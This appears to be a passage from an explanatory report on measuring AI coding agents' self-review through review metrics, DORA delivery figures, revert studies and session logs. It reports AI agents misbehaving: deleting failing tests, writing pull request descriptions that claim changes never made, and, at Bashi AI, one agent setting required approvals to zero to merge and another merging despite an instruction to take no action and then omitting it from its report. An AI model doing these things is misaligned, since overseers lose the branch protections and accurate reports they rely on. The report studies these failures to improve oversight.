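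| Revision rounds | How much rework a change needed | Falls, because rounds move into the agent's session | Finding changes that were still difficult after the agent had finished |
| Time to approval | Reviewers' workload and priorities, and sometimes their care | May fall because less needs fixing or because reviewers trust the agent | Measuring delay, and spotting large changes that someone approved within minutes |
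| Acceptance rate | Whether the project wanted the change and found it good enough | Rises when the agent repairs or abandons bad drafts before submission | Judging whether maintainers want the work an agent submits |
| Change requests | That a reviewer found a problem worth delaying the change for | Falls for problems the agent can find, so that more of the rest involve missing knowledge | Learning what internal review misses |

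The amount of activity on a pull request was never very informative. Ehsani and colleagues found that neither the number of comments nor the amount of revision helped predict whether maintainers would merge an agent's change, while each failed automated check lowered the odds by about 15 percent. Nachuma and Zibran found that whether a change had received any review was the strongest predictor of a merge, and that the number of commits added little. Maintainers probably choose to review changes that already look promising, so a review doesn't necessarily cause the merge. Still, knowing that a person reviewed a change is more useful to an overseer than knowing how many comments they left.

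Time to approval is easy to misread because most of it may be waiting. A two-day approval may include only five minutes of reading. Among pull requests that received a review, Nachuma and Zibran found that those that had waited longer for it were more likely to be merged. They attribute this to how projects set priorities. A very short time is more informative, since nobody can read 1,000 lines in two minutes, but the reviewer may have read the code before the pull request was opened.

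Change requests are probably the most useful of the five, if a team reads them instead of counting them. The formal option to request changes captures only some of them. In Chowdhury and Ferdous's data, 79 percent of the pull requests with review comments had neither a formal approval nor a formal change request. A better list of change requests would include every comment that led to a change and every commit a reviewer added.

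Each item on such a list is a problem that the agent missed or left in place and a later reviewer caught. If three of this month's items concern annual contracts, the team can give the sales department's pricing rules to the agent and its critic. The comments about contracts should then stop and, unlike with most drops in comments, the team would have a good idea why.

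## What delivery metrics detect after a change is merged

Defects that nobody catches before the merge reach production, and some cause failures there. Internal review can prevent those failures only by removing the defects.

In the two-stage model, 18 visible findings could mean either 12 or 62 escaped defects. If half of the escaped defects cause a noticeable failure within three months, there will be 6 failures in the first case and 31 in the second, so a manager who waits three months can tell the two cases apart.

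### The five DORA measures

The best-known delivery metrics come from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that published its first study in 2014. Harvey lists five in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*. Lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time measure throughput, meaning how many changes a team can get into production. Change fail rate and rework rate measure instability, meaning how often deployments go wrong.

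| Measure | Formula | Where the clock or count starts | Whether internal review shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time of deployment − time of commit | The commit | Only if the agent commits before it has finished reviewing |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments ÷ length of the period | The deployment | No |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time service is restored − time the deployment fails | The failure in production | Only when an agent reviews its own emergency fix |
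| Change fail rate | Deployments that need immediate intervention ÷ all deployments | The deployment | Indirectly, if it removes defects that would have caused failures |
| Deployment rework rate | Unplanned deployments that fix production problems ÷ all deployments | The unplanned deployment | Indirectly, for the same reason |

Lead time is the easiest to misread. Suppose the billing agent finishes its first draft at 9:00, reviews and repairs it until 9:50, and the change reaches production at 15:00. If the agent commits the draft immediately, the lead time is six hours. If it commits only the repaired version, the lead time is 5 hours and 10 minutes, even though the work took just as long. Lead time also falls when reviewers ask for fewer corrections, which can happen because the code needed fewer or because the reviewers missed more problems.

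Rework rate is the newest of DORA's five metrics. DORA's researchers thought that change fail rate was a proxy for how much rework a team has to do, and in 2024 they added a direct measure of rework to test this (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*).

The retry error shows why the extra measure helps. The billing function worked for two weeks before customers complained, so the team might not count the original deployment as one that needed immediate intervention. But the revert counts as rework because it was an unplanned deployment to fix a problem customers had noticed.

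A team could also leave the incident out of its recovery time. In 2023 DORA limited that measure to failures caused by a change, which excludes events such as a data centre outage. The double charges occurred only because a function was faulty and the payment service was slow, so a team that blamed the payment service would record no failed deployment.

### More deployments can hide more failures

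Suppose a team has 50 failures in 1,000 deployments one year and 80 failures in 2,000 deployments the next. Its change fail rate falls from 5 to 4 percent, even though the number of failures rises by 60 percent. The rate helps in judging the risk of one more deployment, but customers are affected by the total number of failures.

The rate can also fall because a team divides its work differently. If agents split every task into two changes and the team deploys each separately, the same number of failures gives half the rate. The team may have good reasons to split its work this way. For example, Harvey recommends small changes because teams can recover from them more easily.

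Large increases in the volume of code changes are now common enough to matter. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, then reviewed its testing and its ability to undo bad releases.

*30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reports about 18.5 incidents per quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Honeycomb merged about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before in both 2026 quarters, so incidents per pull request were about 30 percent below the old level in the first quarter and about 15 percent above it in the second.

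Looking at either quarter alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Honeycomb had 85 incidents across the two quarters, compared with the roughly 93 it would have had if incidents had grown exactly in line with pull requests. The company concludes that incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes.

Honeycomb's engineers had begun handing whole tasks to agents in February 2026, so agent code doesn't appear to have made each change much riskier there. But the people on call had nearly three times as many incidents in the second quarter, and Honeycomb says this strained them. The company had no spectacular failures, which it attributes to safeguards such as limited access rights and switches for turning off new features.

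### Small changes in the failure rate take years to detect

Failures are rare, so a team needs many deployments to tell a real change in their rate from chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a team needs roughly this many deployments both before and after the change:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

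For a rise from 5 to 6 percent, *n* is a little over 8,000 deployments. A team that deploys 40 times every working day would need about 200 working days before the change and another 200 after it. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but one bad configuration can make several deployments in a row fail, so the team would need more time than this.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives an example of such a rise. An imaginary company adopts AI and goes from 50 deployments a year with a 5 percent failure rate to 56 with a 6 percent rate. Each failure takes four hours to repair and costs $100,000 an hour, so the company loses an extra $344,000 a year. But failures rise only from an average of 2.5 a year to about 3.4. The company would need around 150 years of deployment data from before it adopted AI, and as much again from after, to detect the higher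 failure rate.

Larger effects need far fewer deployments to detect. A rise from 5 to 10 percent needs only about 430 on each side. Changes in more frequent events are also easier to detect. A rise from 20 to 24 percent needs about 1,700 deployments on each side, fewer than a rise from 5 to 6 percent, though both are increases of one fifth.

This favours rework rate in many teams. In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 47 percent said that more than 16 percent of their deployments were unplanned bug fixes. Only 38 percent reported a change fail rate above 16 percent.

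A company could collect enough data sooner by combining its teams' results, but Harvey warns against mixing applications that differ widely. If a team that maintains a fragile old system deploys less this year, the company's overall failure rate can fall even though no team's rate has changed.

### Delay and the search for the faulty change

Defects can take weeks to cause a failure. If the billing company turns on internal review on 1 April, some of April's failures will come from changes it merged in February and March. A fairer comparison would group failures by the month the company merged the faulty change, and allow each month's changes the same amount of time to fail.

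Delivery metrics can be used to judge a particular change only if the team knows which change caused each failure. This is hard to establish because a single deployment can contain many changes, and several people or agents may since have edited the same file. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that carried a bug-fix label and edited a file that an earlier agent pull request had also changed. Within 30 days, 22.9 percent of merged agent pull requests had such an apparent fix. After the researchers and a language model checked what each apparent fix did, they found that only 4.5 percent of the agent pull requests had one that corrected their own changes. A dashboard that links fixes to changes by file name could therefore overstate failures about fivefold.

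It can be just as hard to know whether an agent wrote the faulty change. Honeycomb examined 96 merges by a bot that works without a person in the session. More than half lacked the label that normally marks Claude as a co-author. Honeycomb could identify those as the bot's work only because the bot has its own account, which agents on programmers' computers usually lack.

### What DORA's surveys found

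In the 2025 survey, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput and higher instability. The link with throughput had been negative a year earlier, when DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5 percent drop in throughput and a 7.2 percent rise in instability.

The 2025 results are in standard deviations rather than percentages, so they don't show whether instability rose by more or less than before. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvement was not huge but was "decidedly an improvement."

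DORA tested whether instability did less damage among heavier users of AI and found no sign that it did. Instability was still linked to burnout and to worse products. These results don't support the argument some people make that instability matters less when AI helps a team fix things quickly.

The survey is weak evidence about agents that review their own work. DORA ran it in June and July 2025, before Google and GitHub added critics to their agents, and 61 percent of respondents had never used AI in an agent mode. The survey measured adoption by how much people relied on AI and trusted it, and how readily they turned to it. The same people estimated their teams' failure rates, so general optimism could affect both sets of answers.

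DORA's 2026 report on return on investment takes its estimate of AI's effects from the 2025 survey. It calls the added failures an "instability tax" and treats them as part of a temporary dip when organisations adopt AI. The dip may prove temporary, but the report has no later survey data to support this, and instability rose with AI adoption in both 2024 and 2025.

### Figures from Faros

Two figures that often appear alongside DORA's results, 21 percent more completed tasks and 98 percent more merged pull requests, come from Faros, not from DORA's survey. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says the company published the figures two months before DORA's report appeared. The article discusses both sets of results, which may explain the confusion.

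Faros published worse figures in 2026, based on records from 22,000 developers at its customers. It compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use within each organisation. In the periods of highest use, monthly incidents were higher by 57.9 percent, bugs per developer by 54 percent, and incidents per pull request by 242.7 percent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If incidents rose by 57.9 percent and incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that developers merged pull requests at a 16.2 percent higher rate. Faros may have averaged the percentage changes of separate organisations, which would give a large effect to a few that had hardly any incidents at the start. Whatever the cause, the tripled ratio doesn't mean that customers had three times as many failures. Faros cautions that the figure is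 not a probability, although its headline calls it one.

Faros also reports that code churn, which it defines as lines deleted divided by lines added, rose by 861 percent. It offers three explanations, and only the first suggests that the AI code was bad. Developers may be replacing poor AI code, cleaning up old code they never had time for, or improving recent work sooner than they used to.

Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a team. DORA says that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros says that even its strongest customers got worse. Faros has the advantage of using records instead of opinions, but its comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed over two years. Faros also sells measurement, so it benefits when customers worry about what they aren't measuring.

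### Does a passing build mean better code?

CircleCI sells continuous integration, a service that builds and tests code whenever someone pushes a change. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches, where teams keep their merged code, had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner and running more checks in each run.

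The recovery could come from better first drafts or from more testing before submission. Suppose 30 of every 100 agent changes contain an error that the tests would catch. If the agents fix 20 of them in their own sessions, the success rate rises from 70 to 90 percent. It would also be 90 percent if only 10 first drafts contained such an error and the agents fixed none of them before submission.

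The additional checks make the recovery more impressive, because each one gives a run another chance to fail. So the code that reaches the main branch probably passes more of the tests than it did at the start of the year. But CircleCI's checks run after an agent has pushed its code, so its data don't show how much agents test in their own sessions. A team could find out by running the same tests on saved first drafts and the submitted versions.

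Teams may also have become more selective about what they merge. Since the first quarter, the number of active workflows had grown by 40 percent on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, but by only 17 percent on main branches. If teams leave their weaker changes unmerged, the success rate on main rises even if agents write no better code. An agent can also raise that rate by removing a failing test. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim mentions silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen with AI.

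### Reverts and later fixes

Researchers have tracked agent-written code after it was merged, mostly using pull requests from the AIDev collection. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts within 90 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes within 30 days and checked that each one corrected the earlier change.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Followed by a verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
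|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Humans | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate but the highest fix rate, so a team choosing an agent would reach opposite conclusions about it depending on which rate they compared.

A team can deal with a faulty change by reverting it or by fixing it. If a fix takes an agent only a few minutes, its user has less reason to revert the original change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that in 69.6 percent of verified fixes to agent code, the agent that wrote the code also opened the fix. A team that counts only reverts would miss these fixes.

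Kraishan's comparison with humans also has weaknesses. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, but many of the agent ones come from other projects, whose maintainers may revert changes more or less readily. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages for the file each pull request changed most, so the count may include reverts of someone else's changes to that file.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made a more careful comparison, within the same projects and months. The odds that a change needed a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference was small, at 3.7 percent of agent changes against 2.3 percent of human ones. Agent code may have more defects, or the difference may be partly due to people looking harder for faults in it. Half of the fixes in the 30-day follow-up came in the first week,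 so the study probably caught the more obvious faults.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones. When a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict. But the bug-fix measure counts only fixes by people, so it misses many of the bugs in agent code if agents repair most of their own faults, as they did in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data.

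### Churn and how long code lasts

Other studies measure how soon somebody changes the new code. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests had nearly the same number of follow-up commits as humans' but were almost ten times as large, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52. Dividing by size therefore produces most of the difference in one of Kraishan's measures, where Claude Code did about ten times better, with a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for humans.

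*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much measurement choices affect comparisons of agent and human code. It followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and compared the two kinds of code in 88 ways. The comparisons varied, for example, in how they followed a line when it moved, what they counted as a modification, and whether they compared code only within the same project.

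Rahman and colleagues found that code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, whichever statistical method they used. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, so the lines aren't independent. After they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, no more than after they shuffled the labels at random.

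They also checked how well programs can identify why somebody changed a line. Labels from language models matched human labels about as well as two people's labels matched each other, but simple keyword rules did much worse. Under the keyword rules, people also seemed to change Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, but the human labels didn't confirm this. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that identifies bug fixes or reverts from the words in commit messages.

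How long code survives would be a doubtful measure of its quality even if it could be measured perfectly. The retry error lasted two weeks because nobody knew about it. Good code in a growing product may change within days because customers like what it does and ask for more.

Most of this code predates the built-in critics, so repeating Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study with more recent code would help show whether internal review has reduced the number of later fixes.

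### A merge says little about later quality

Since defects can survive both tests and reviewers, a merge is weak evidence that a change works. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated analyser to compare code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. The fixes often introduced new problems. Most concerned style and structure, while bugs were rarer but often severe. Some agents appeared to introduce more problems than others, mostly because they made larger changes.

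A more direct test is to run the merged code and see whether it does what the agent claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement and three delivered less. The other nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. The researchers chose only changes that included a new or altered test, so the proportions may not hold for all merged changes that agents make to speed up software.

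In one case, Devin told the maintainers of a scheduling program that it had cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and it was merged about an hour after Devin proposed it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. If the claim had been wrong, the software would have stayed as slow as before, but this would not have counted as a failure under any DORA measure.

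Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, and found almost no overall difference in what was visible in the pull request at the time of the merge. Within a project, however, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. If agents do more of their repairs before the first commit, commit count will probably become a weaker signal too.

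### Which measures are hardest to distort

Measures of what happens to customers are the hardest for internal review to distort. If an agent doesn't fix the retry error in its session, customers pay twice, even if it writes a more reassuring description of the change. A team can therefore learn most from the number of incidents, together with the harm they did and the number of changes it deployed.

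Change fail rate and rework rate are almost as good if the team also reports the totals behind them. Revert counts are more useful when they include later fixes. Lead time and build success rates are the easiest to distort, because simply moving work into the agent's session can improve them.

People can still distort any of these figures. A team with a target for its change fail rate may stop counting small failures. Harvey warns against turning the measures into goals, much as Fagan refused to let managers use inspection results to judge programmers.

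The DORA instability measures also weight every failure equally, so they can improve while the few failures that do the most damage continue. A team would notice this if it recorded how many customers each incident affected and how much money it cost them.

Some defects never cause a reported incident. If the contract error had reached production, a large customer might have paid the higher price for months without checking the bill. Faults in rarely used code, and code that works but is hard to change, may also go unrecorded for years.

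Security flaws are the most serious example. Kraishan searched new code for suspicious patterns and found at least one in 2.9 percent of agent pull requests and 4.6 percent of human ones. Among Claude Code's pull requests, which were much larger, the figure was 9.5 percent. The most common types included passwords and access keys written directly into the code. Not every match is a real vulnerability, but a real one can do no visible harm for years. The billing function would work with the payment service's key written in its code, and every delivery metric would look normal until somebody stole the key. To learn how many such flaws exist, a team has to look for them, for example through audits or by planting known defects.

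## What agent logs keep and what they leave out

Delivery metrics show, at best, the errors that every review missed. A team needs a record of the session to learn about errors that the agent fixed before submission. In the billing example, that record would include the draft that charged $46, the failed tests and both repairs. Whether anyone can still read it depends on the tool, where it ran and how long ago.

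### Six layers of record

The agent writes some parts of the log, and the software around it writes the rest. When the test of a mid-month switch fails, the test program records that it expected $45 and got $46. If the agent then writes that it has fixed the day count, the only evidence of the fix is the agent's statement until the test passes. The agent can also influence the test program's output, because it chooses which tests to run and often writes them, but it doesn't write that output itself.

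| Layer | Who writes it | Who can usually read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Git stores the files; the agent writes the message | Anyone with access to the repository | As long as the project's history, unless someone rewrites it |
| Pull request summary | The agent | Anyone with access to the repository | As long as the pull request |
| Tool calls and outputs | The agent writes the call; the tool writes the output | Everyone in the repository for Copilot's cloud agent; the programmer for a local session | From 30 days (Claude Code's default) to the life of the account (Copilot's cloud agent) |
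| Intermediate file states | The surrounding software, if it takes snapshots | The programmer, for Claude Code | Claude Code deletes them on the same schedule as the session |
| Critic messages | The critic, which may be the same model | Whoever can read the session log | As long as the session log |
| Reasoning | The model, though another model may rewrite it as a summary | For the full text of OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, only the vendor | A summary lasts only if the tool requests and stores it |

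Commits are among the most durable records, but they often lack the early drafts. Many teams combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, so the main history contains only the repaired version. Commits also don't always show who did the work. Agents on programmers' own computers usually commit through the programmer's account, but GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its cloud agent's commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

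### How long session logs last

Copilot's cloud agent has the longest-lasting logs. GitHub keeps them for the life of the account, according to its owner, Microsoft, but keeps most other Copilot prompts from outside a code editor for 28 days. The logs therefore outlast the official check results, which GitHub eventually deletes.

Finding the relevant part of a log can take some effort. GitHub says that Copilot's logs have collapsed subagent activity by default since March 2026. Subagents are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task, such as studying the existing code. Readers can expand the entry to see everything, but if a critic runs as a subagent, someone who only skims the log will miss its objections.

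Copilot also has a searchable history of past sessions. It stores up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, according to Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle*, so the end of a long critique may be missing. GitHub says people can search only the sessions they started themselves. An auditor therefore can't use the search to find every warning about payments that a team's agents received.

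Large companies can have their Copilot session data sent to their own systems and decide how long to keep it, but an administrator has to turn this on first. Otherwise, they can request the data from GitHub when they need it, but GitHub provides only the last 48 hours.

Claude Code stores its transcripts on the programmer's computer. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool goes into the transcript, including file contents and command output. The program also saves snapshots of files as it works. Pearce concludes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that these snapshots let users return their code to an earlier state. By default, Claude Code deletes both transcripts and snapshots after 30 days. A programmer can change this period or stop the program from writing transcripts, and a company can set its own period for the machines it manages.

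Suppose an agent finishes the billing function on a laptop on 1 March, and customers complain about double charges on 22 March. The team has about nine days left to check the transcript for a critic's warning about the retry error. If the contract error had reached production instead, and a customer had noticed it in June, the transcript would already be gone.

The copy on Anthropic's servers is a poor backup. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Data usage* listed a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, and some large customers could choose to have nothing stored. Users of Claude Code's web version can delete a session at any time.

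Companies have a good reason to delete transcripts. Claude Code stores them unencrypted on the programmer's computer, and if a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it. A company that keeps every transcript for its auditors may therefore be keeping passwords too. Anthropic suggests shorter retention as one way to limit the exposure.

Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's security monitoring system receives every automated approval, tool call and message between agents, along with the signals behind each decision. People review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the company updates its coding agents' instructions. The new instructions preserve some of what a human reviewer would have learned from the bug, even if nobody reads the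 original session.

### What remains of the model's reasoning

An agent's reasoning might explain why it dismissed a warning, but the largest vendors don't release the full text. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, explains that developers can receive either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return no readable reasoning by default. The response does include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program sends back so that the model can continue its work. A team could store this copy but couldn't read it.

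Some Claude models also write short progress updates before they use a tool, about what they have just found and what they will do next. The default setting hides these updates too. The models also write fewer of them at higher effort and during long series of tool calls, when they would probably be most useful to an overseer.

OpenAI has a similar policy. According to its guide *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, developers receive a summary of the model's reasoning only if they ask for one, but they can always see how many tokens (pieces of text) the model used for reasoning. In one of the guide's examples, reasoning took up 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced.

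These defaults apply to developers who build on the models, and a finished product can use different settings. Copilot's session logs include what GitHub calls the agent's internal reasoning, which is presumably a summary when the underlying model comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Teams that run an open-weight model themselves can keep all of its reasoning. Ronacher points out that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS writes its reasoning as ordinary text before the answer.

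Even the full text would be the model's own account of its work. If the billing agent writes that the retry is safe because the payment service ignores duplicate charges, the text shows that the agent produced this argument, but not that the argument is true or that it is why the agent left the code alone. An agent's writing can also have little effect on its actions, as when Fei and colleagues' agents found serious problems in their own reports and left the conclusions unchanged.

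The model that writes a summary may also leave out a doubt that seemed minor. A reader can check some statements against the tool calls. For example, an agent's claim about duplicate charges has some support if the log shows that the agent opened the payment service's documentation and found a passage about them, but the claim was a guess if the agent never looked.

### Pull request descriptions compared with the code

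The pull request description is the self-report that most reviewers read. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared 23,247 of these descriptions from the AIDev collection with the accompanying code. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. They found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent.

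In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score detected only 55 percent of the misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not misleading. The true share could well be higher than 1.7 percent, though it is probably still small.

Gong and colleagues then read 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly misleading. In 45 percent, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. Another 22 percent left out significant changes, and 19 percent were generic or unfinished text.

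Maintainers merged 28 percent of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80 percent of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 and had only 8 of those merged. Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20, which is weaker evidence that reviewers notice when a description is wrong. Many of the Copilot cases may have been abandoned drafts rather than attempts to pass off bad work, since the agent originally opened a draft pull request before it had finished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases indicating that the work is only starting.

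A description can also match the final code and still leave out everything that happened in the session, which matters more for internal review. If the billing agent wrote "Adds daily billing for customers who switch plans," Gong and colleagues' method would probably find nothing wrong, whether the agent had made one attempt or ten. It would also miss a false claim about how the code behaves, such as that the function never charges anyone twice.

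Google's agent Jules shows how little a standard summary may contain. As it works, Jules displays a feed of completed steps, outputs and errors. Google's *Reviewing code changes* lists the contents of the final summary as the files changed, the running time, the number of lines, the branch name and the commit message. A reader could not tell from these items whether any test had failed along the way.

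### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI

Logs can also fail to show who made a decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a service company protects its customers' data, and wanted to show the auditor that every change had an approver other than its author.

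The engineering team was Manji, the technical lead, and two engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged finished work. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the rules protecting the main branch.

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent's work. Another 428 had no such sign but came from Manji's account, and agents had probably opened nearly all of them. Transcripts existed to check 342 of these, and they showed that an agent session had opened 330.

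Claude Code had deleted transcripts older than about 30 days, so the surviving ones began on 14 September. Manji searched about 2,200 session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then matched those commands to events in GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

From 3 October, the rule for the main branch worked as intended. People and agents made 263 merges into it, excluding those by a bot that updates software packages. Each had an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test, both for the exact version merged. But 71 (27 percent) relied only on an approval from Manji's account, and the transcripts showed that an agent had submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71 cases, there were also signs that an agent had helped write the code, but GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work.

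| Step | What GitHub's records show | What the transcripts add | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | The account that opened the pull request, and any agent markers | The session that opened it | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | Nothing about what the reviewer read | The agent's own review | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept | Nothing | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
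| Submitting the approval | The account, version and time | The session that submitted it | Nothing important |
| Merging | The account and time | The session or script that ran the merge | Who had told it to |

Manji decided to accept some of these changes and told an agent to submit the approval. In other cases, Manji told an agent to review the code critically and decide whether to approve it. Both left the same command in the transcript and the same approval on GitHub, and Manji kept no record of which was which. Nobody can now establish how many of the 71 approvals lacked a human decision.

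An engineer approved the other 192 merges, but these may not have been purely human decisions either. GitHub records a review as one approval even when agents did part of the work, and Manji didn't have the transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer said that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post, but usually read only "a good part of the diff."

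Transcripts showed some events that GitHub's records alone would not have. On 29 September, before the rule was firmly in place, an agent ran a script that reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, and the company's plan didn't include the full audit log. Without the transcripts, Manji would have had to rely on the company's change log, which agents had helped to write.

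That change log was sometimes wrong. On 1 October, a script merged four pull requests and recorded that their tests had passed. GitHub's records showed that three had failed the required test and that the test had not started on the fourth before the merge. The script had read a summary of the checks instead of the required test's result.

An agent's report can also leave out actions the agent was told not to take. In August, Manji told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Manji learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

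The study covers one small company. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers and wrote the study with help from Claude, and no auditor has examined the evidence. Still, most of the findings reflect badly on Manji, and the figures on approvals and tests come from GitHub's records rather than from memory. The study shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Standards for agent logs

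No common format yet covers all these records. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a proposal for recording which lines of code came from a person and which from an AI model, with a link to the conversation that produced them. In November 2026 it was still at version 0.1.0, a request for comments. By design, it leaves out judgements about quality, and it has no standard fields for findings or test results, though a tool could add its own. It also doesn't specify where to store the data. If the link leads to a conversation that the vendor deletes after 30 days, the record will then show only that some AI model wrote the line.

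OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, is developing standard names for the steps an agent takes, including its tool calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* was still marked "Development" in April 2026. In May, Greptime (2026), a database company that follows the project, found no public date for a stable version. One recent version added a standard event for evaluations, which might be used to record a critic's findings.

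*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to tell whether someone has altered the log. It proposes a format for recording messages, tool calls and reasoning that uses cryptography to make the record verifiable. Birkholz and colleagues argue that the format is needed because each vendor now has its own. They have submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has reached a second version but isn't a standard. Cryptography could show that nobody had changed the billing agent's statement about duplicate charges, but not that the statement was true.

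### A minimal record

A team could preserve most of the signals that internal review removes from the pull request by keeping four items for each change, without keeping whole transcripts. The table shows these items for a version of the billing example in which a critic warns about the retry error and the agent dismisses the warning.

| Item | Entry in the billing example | Who should write it |
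|---|---|---|
| First-draft snapshot | Version 1, which charges $46 | The software that runs the agent |
| Findings and what happened to them | "Switch day counted twice": fixed in version 3. "Retry may charge twice": dismissed, because the agent assumed that the payment service ignores duplicates | The critic writes the finding and the agent gives its reason; the software adds the versions and times |
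| Test results for each version | The $45 test fails on version 1 ($46) and version 2 ($43), and passes on version 3 | The test program |
| Reviewer and decider | The critic's model and instructions, the human reviewer, and the person who accepted the final version | The software for the critic; people through accounts that no agent can use |

The team needs a fixed rule for when to take the snapshot, or the agent could repair its draft beforehand. The software might save the files when the agent first asks for a critique, runs all the tests or tries to finish, whichever comes first. Some agents test each small piece as they write it, so no rule will capture an equally complete draft every time.

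An agent that dismisses a finding should record the reason along with the label, because "dismissed" alone would leave the reviewer of the billing function with nothing to check. The agent is still reporting on itself, but a person can test the reason it gives.

Each test result should include the test's name, the code version and the run's start and finish times. With that information, the script at Bashi AI could have detected that it was about to merge failed code. The team should also record what a test includes, because its contents can change while its name stays the same. Bashi AI's required check was still called "test" after the company split it into several jobs in October.

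The decision is the hardest item to record reliably. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from people on a set list. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. Bashi AI hadn't yet tried these measures when Manji wrote the study.

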